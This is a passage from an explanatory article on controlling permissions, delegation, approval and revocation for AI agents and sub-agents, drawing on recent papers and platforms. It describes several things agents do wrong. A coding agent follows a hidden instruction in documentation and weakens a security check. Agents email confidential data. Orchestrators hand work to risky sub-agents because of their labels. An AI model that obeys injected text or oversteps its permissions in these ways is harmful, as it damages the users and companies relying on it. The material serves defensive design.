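OpenClaw lets the operator take away a sub-agent's tools. When a sub-agent starts, it gets a copy of the tool rules that apply to its requester at that point, and sub-agents at the deepest level can't start others. But no setting stops any agent from using the installation's shared credentials. If those include the company's key for a model provider, all 3,905 sub-agents can use it.

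*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes declaring the limits for the whole application in advance. A specification lists which types of sub-agent an agent may start, how many, to what depth, and with which permissions. In the sample specification, a coordinator may have three sub-agents and a delegation depth of two. The whole application may spend one dollar, run for 180 seconds and make 40 calls to a language model, so even a badly designed tree of agents has to stop.

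The orchestrator can request a new agent or a permission change, but a separate program that doesn't use a model checks each request against the specification, which the orchestrator can't edit. Luo and Leon-Garcia built a prototype and ran it 50 times on each of three specifications, with deliberate faults in half the runs. A script approved every request sent for human review, so the runs tested whether the software paused for review, but not whether a person would have made a good decision.

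### Passing on less than one holds

An agent that has a permission needn't be allowed to pass it on. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), suggests "meta-permissions", which determine what an agent may grant to its sub-agents. An agent may be good at a task without being able to judge whether another agent is competent or trustworthy. The coding agent, for example, could have permission to write to the repository but not to let a sub-agent write there.

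With this change, *P* becomes the smaller set of permissions that the parent may pass on. If a delegating agent can't judge the recipient, Tomašev and colleagues would have an outside verifier examine the proposal and approve the transfer. Permissions would also depend on risk. Agents could have standing permissions for routine, reversible work, but would receive access to critical systems only when a task needs it and only until the task ends. The scheme is a proposal that they haven't tested in experiments.

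Some tokens can enforce the narrowing. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that use attenuating tokens, to which a holder can add restrictions but from which it can't remove any. One type, the macaroon, works as follows:

1. The issuer computes a signature *s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, *id*) from a secret key *k* and the token's identifier. HMAC is a function that produces a short fingerprint of a text using a key.
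2. The coding agent adds a restriction *c*, such as "read only". It computes *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *c*) and gives the testing agent the identifier, the restriction and *s*₁, but not *s*₀.
3. The code host knows *k*, so it can repeat both calculations. It accepts the token only if the result matches *s*₁ and the request obeys the restriction.

The testing agent can't widen its permissions by removing "read only", because that would require *s*₀, which it can't compute from *s*₁. But the coding agent still has *s*₀ and could carelessly pass that on instead, so the token doesn't guarantee that a parent narrows the permissions it gives its child.

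Tallam reports that a related design by Sunil Prakash checks a token in 0.049 milliseconds and rejected all 600 attempted attacks in its designer's tests. If those figures hold elsewhere, the delay is no reason to avoid checking tokens at every step.

Limits on quantity need separate treatment. Suppose the developer lets an agent buy one software licence, and it delegates the purchase to two sub-agents, each with permission to buy one. Together they can buy two. Zhou and Zhang address this with a shared record in which an agent reserves the purchase before making it. Checking what remains and reserving it must happen in a single step, or both sub-agents could reserve the same licence. A retry after a timeout needs the same identifier as the original attempt so the seller can recognise a duplicate.

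### Seven requirements for a whole job

Tallam argues that permission has to hold across a whole job, including every delegation and every combination of results. The paper derives seven requirements:

1. Each agent has its own identity with explicit, limited permissions.
2. Every delegation is explicit and limited, and leaves a record.
3. The system checks permission each time an agent retrieves data, not only when the job starts.
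4. The operator can forbid combinations of sources, even if an agent may read each source separately.
5. A single record covers the whole job, so a reviewer can assess it without running it again.
6. The operator chooses whether the system checks permission at the start, at each access or before it delivers the result.
7. If an access turns out to have been unauthorized, the system can find every result that used it.

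The fourth requirement exposes a gap in the intersection rule. The rule narrows permissions at each step down a chain, but a parent agent can still combine the information its sub-agents return. Suppose one sub-agent reads sick leave listed by staff number and another reads the staff directory. Each has only the access its task needs, but the parent can combine their answers to learn which colleagues are ill. Tallam doesn't claim a general solution, but suggests recording which sources went into a result and forbidding known bad combinations.

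As evidence, Tallam describes three failures on one production platform, none of which involved an attacker. In one, the software failed to limit a user's session to a workspace and silently continued with access beyond it. In another, the platform reported that a user had successfully entered a workspace, although it hadn't applied the workspace's limits. In the third, extensions could present valid credentials even though the platform couldn't verify where their container images came from.

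Developers fixed the first two by making the request fail when the limits aren't applied, and the third by building extensions from verified images. Tallam acknowledges that three cases from one system don't prove the model. But they do support a simpler lesson, that an orchestration service should refuse to start an agent if it can't work out or apply the narrow permissions, instead of giving the agent its parent's full access.

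### Approval that an agent can't give itself

Some permissions are too risky for an agent to use alone, even when its user and parent both have them. *Context Kubernetes* (Mouzouni, 2026) presents a prototype that supplies agents with company documents and controls their actions. The prototype requires an agent's permissions to be a strict subset of its user's, *P*ₐ ⊂ *P*ᵤ, so the user always has at least one permission the agent lacks. The intersection rule alone would allow the two sets to be equal.

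The prototype also sorts the agent's actions by the approval they need. An agent can read documents freely, but the user has to confirm an internal message in the agent's interface. Signing a contract requires approval through a separate channel, which has to meet three conditions:

- The channel is outside the environment in which the agent runs.
- The agent can neither read it nor write to it.
- The person approving has to authenticate again with a separate factor, such as a code or a fingerprint.

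Mouzouni compared these conditions with the published designs of agent platforms from Microsoft, Salesforce, AWS and Google. All four can involve a person, but none met all three conditions. Microsoft's came closest to meeting the first because it can request information by email, but the reply returns to the agent's workflow as text that later steps can read.

The experiments give modest support for the design. In Mouzouni's five attack scenarios, flat permissions blocked none, ordinary roles blocked four, and the prototype blocked all five. Ordinary roles didn't stop an agent from emailing confidential prices, because its role permitted sending email. The prototype stopped it by requiring separate approval for sending email. The prototype didn't recognise the prices, so it would also have delayed a harmless message.

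Mouzouni designed the scenarios and invented the data, which describe a ten-person consulting firm. In another test, with 200 queries, the full prototype produced 307 leaks between departments, while a simple filter on document permissions produced none. Mouzouni attributes the difference to a feature that lets queries draw on several departments. A company that cares most about keeping departments' data separate might do better with the filter plus separate approval for risky actions.

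### When a label decides who gets power

An orchestrating agent often chooses which sub-agent does the work, and that choice can determine which one receives permission to change things. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the name shown for a sub-agent affects the choice. Its benchmark, TrustFork, has 1,890 tasks built from 30 scenarios, such as a disk-cleaning tool that deletes too much. In each task, an orchestrating agent has four sub-agents, one with a risky goal and three that work in the user's interest.

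The researchers could change the model name, performance tier or model family shown for a sub-agent without changing the model behind it. They tested 16 combinations of eight orchestrating models and three kinds of agent software. Of 30,240 attempted runs, 27,826 were valid.

In the eight combinations that used OpenCode, a coding agent, the orchestrating agent obtained the risky sub-agent's response in 25.9% of tasks when the labels showed each sub-agent's true model family, and in 74.6% when the labels were swapped. With swapped labels, the share of tasks in which the risky sub-agent received some of the work rose from 62.3% to 77.7%, and the share in which its response determined what the system did rose from 18.1% to 25.3%.

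Mao and colleagues also looked at cases in which another sub-agent contradicted the risky response. The orchestrating agent still acted on the risky response in 72.0% of these cases, on average across the 16 combinations. This percentage excludes the many runs without contradicting evidence. The researchers list 760 runs, or 2.7% of the valid ones, in which a sub-agent kept its authority after being contradicted.

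The labels may not explain the whole difference, because in the paired examples that the researchers describe, the set of models behind the sub-agents changes along with the label. The results also depend on another language model's judgments of the runs, which agreed reasonably well with experts' on a sample of 96.

The researchers tested three defences with one orchestrating model, Minimax-M3. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements, but the score for harm at the end of a run still rose slightly in two of the three kinds of software. Proving that the labels were genuine raised this harm score in all three, including from 17.6 to 24.1 in OpenCode. Checking before acting helped in two kinds of software but made most measurements worse in the third, OpenClaw. It also increased the time per task in OpenCode from 153 to 341 seconds.

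These results are a reason not to let the model decide permissions from a sub-agent's name. Authentication doesn't change that, because a correctly identified agent can still be misled. If the orchestration service calculates permissions from the user, the parent and the task, the model can still choose a sub-agent for its familiar label, but the sub-agent gets no more permissions than the task needs.

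### What narrow permissions can't prevent

The rule limits what a misled agent can damage, but it doesn't stop the agent from misusing the permissions it has. Suppose the coding agent may read and write only the billing repository. It reads the new date library's documentation, where an attacker has hidden an instruction to weaken a security check in the billing program. The agent makes the change, though it can't alter the other nine teams' programs. Every permission check succeeds because the developer and the parent are both allowed to write to the billing repository and the task requires write access.

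Tallam argues that even a system with perfect authorization would be vulnerable to misleading text, and that a system whose agents nobody could mislead would still have to decide what each of them may read. A system therefore needs narrow permissions even with better models, and with those permissions in place it still needs to review what its agents have done.

The timing of that review matters. When a dangerous action went through in Mao and colleagues' tests, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases. Risk still spread in 13.4% of tasks when a correction came before the first action, compared with 56.5% when it came later. In the billing example, the developer can still reject the change before anyone installs it. She would have no such chance with a deleted database or a sent email, so those actions need a check in advance.

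A company can also split tasks so that no single agent has a dangerous combination of permissions. For example, one agent can read the library's documentation and another can write to the repository. This helps only if the first agent passes the second something more limited than free text, such as a version number, because a summary could include the hidden instruction.

### When the parent stops

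Suppose the developer cancels the job while all three agents are running. Stopping the planning agent doesn't automatically stop the coding agent, which may keep changing files for the cancelled job. The orchestration service therefore has to record which user or agent started each agent, and stop every descendant.

OpenClaw does this when a user cancels an orchestrating agent. When a user resets a conversation, OpenClaw first cancels that conversation's unfinished sub-agents. If it can't stop all of them, it reports a failure and keeps the conversation, so the user knows that some are still running.

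Stopping an agent doesn't cancel tokens that Kubernetes didn't issue, such as the coding agent's repository token. Tomašev and colleagues propose invalidating active tokens along the whole delegation chain when an agent behaves suspiciously. That requires the service to reach every system that accepts them, which may be impossible during a network failure. Expiry works without any message, provided that a sub-agent's token never outlasts its parent's:

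expiry of child = min(expiry of parent, start time + time the task needs).

If the planning agent's token expires at 14:10 and the coding agent starts at 14:05 on a 15-minute task, the coding agent's token should also expire at 14:10, not 14:20. The service can renew both tokens while the job is active. If the service crashes, renewals stop and access ends when the tokens expire, although a legitimate job that needs more time will then fail before it finishes.

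A fast agent can make many calls before even a short-lived token expires. Tallam cites an analysis by Vladyslav Parakhin comparing tokens that expire after a set time with tokens that expire after a set number of uses. After a company withdraws an agent's permission, the number of unauthorized actions under a time limit can grow with the agent's speed multiplied by the token's lifetime, while a limit of *n* uses caps it at *n*. For example, an agent that makes 10 calls a second with a 60-second token could make 600 unauthorized calls. A token limited to five uses would allow at most five, but the agent would need a new token every half second.

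The systems that agents use can also check permission on every call. Microsoft recommends this because a tool that relies on the orchestrator's earlier check becomes the weakest point in the system. OpenClaw does it for some permissions but not others. Before a sub-agent uses stored memory, OpenClaw checks every parent in the chain and blocks access if one has been reset. But if an operator restricts a requester's tools, a sub-agent already running for that person keeps its old copy of the rules. To restrict that sub-agent too, the operator has to tighten the rules for the agent itself or stop the sub-agent.

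Withdrawing access is more complicated when two people or teams share an agent. If the testing agent works for both the billing and payroll teams, cancelling the billing job shouldn't interrupt payroll's. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, VERA, that withdraws delegations individually and lets a shared agent keep its access as long as another independent grant supports it. To follow the intersection rule, the service would also have to keep the two jobs' permissions separate, or the agent could use payroll's access for billing.

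Zhou and Zhang point out that withdrawing access prevents future reads but can't recall information an agent has already sent. It also doesn't cancel a request that another service has accepted. Suppose the coding agent asks the deployment agent to install a program at 13:59 and the connection then fails. Withdrawing the coding agent's token at 14:00 prevents a second request but doesn't show whether the first one succeeded. The orchestration service has to ask the deployment agent, and until it gets an answer, it should assume the installation may have happened.

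Microsoft advises companies to keep an agent's identity stable and set its extra permissions to expire, since temporary access otherwise becomes permanent in practice. It also tells them to rehearse disabling agents, replacing credentials and reversing changes.
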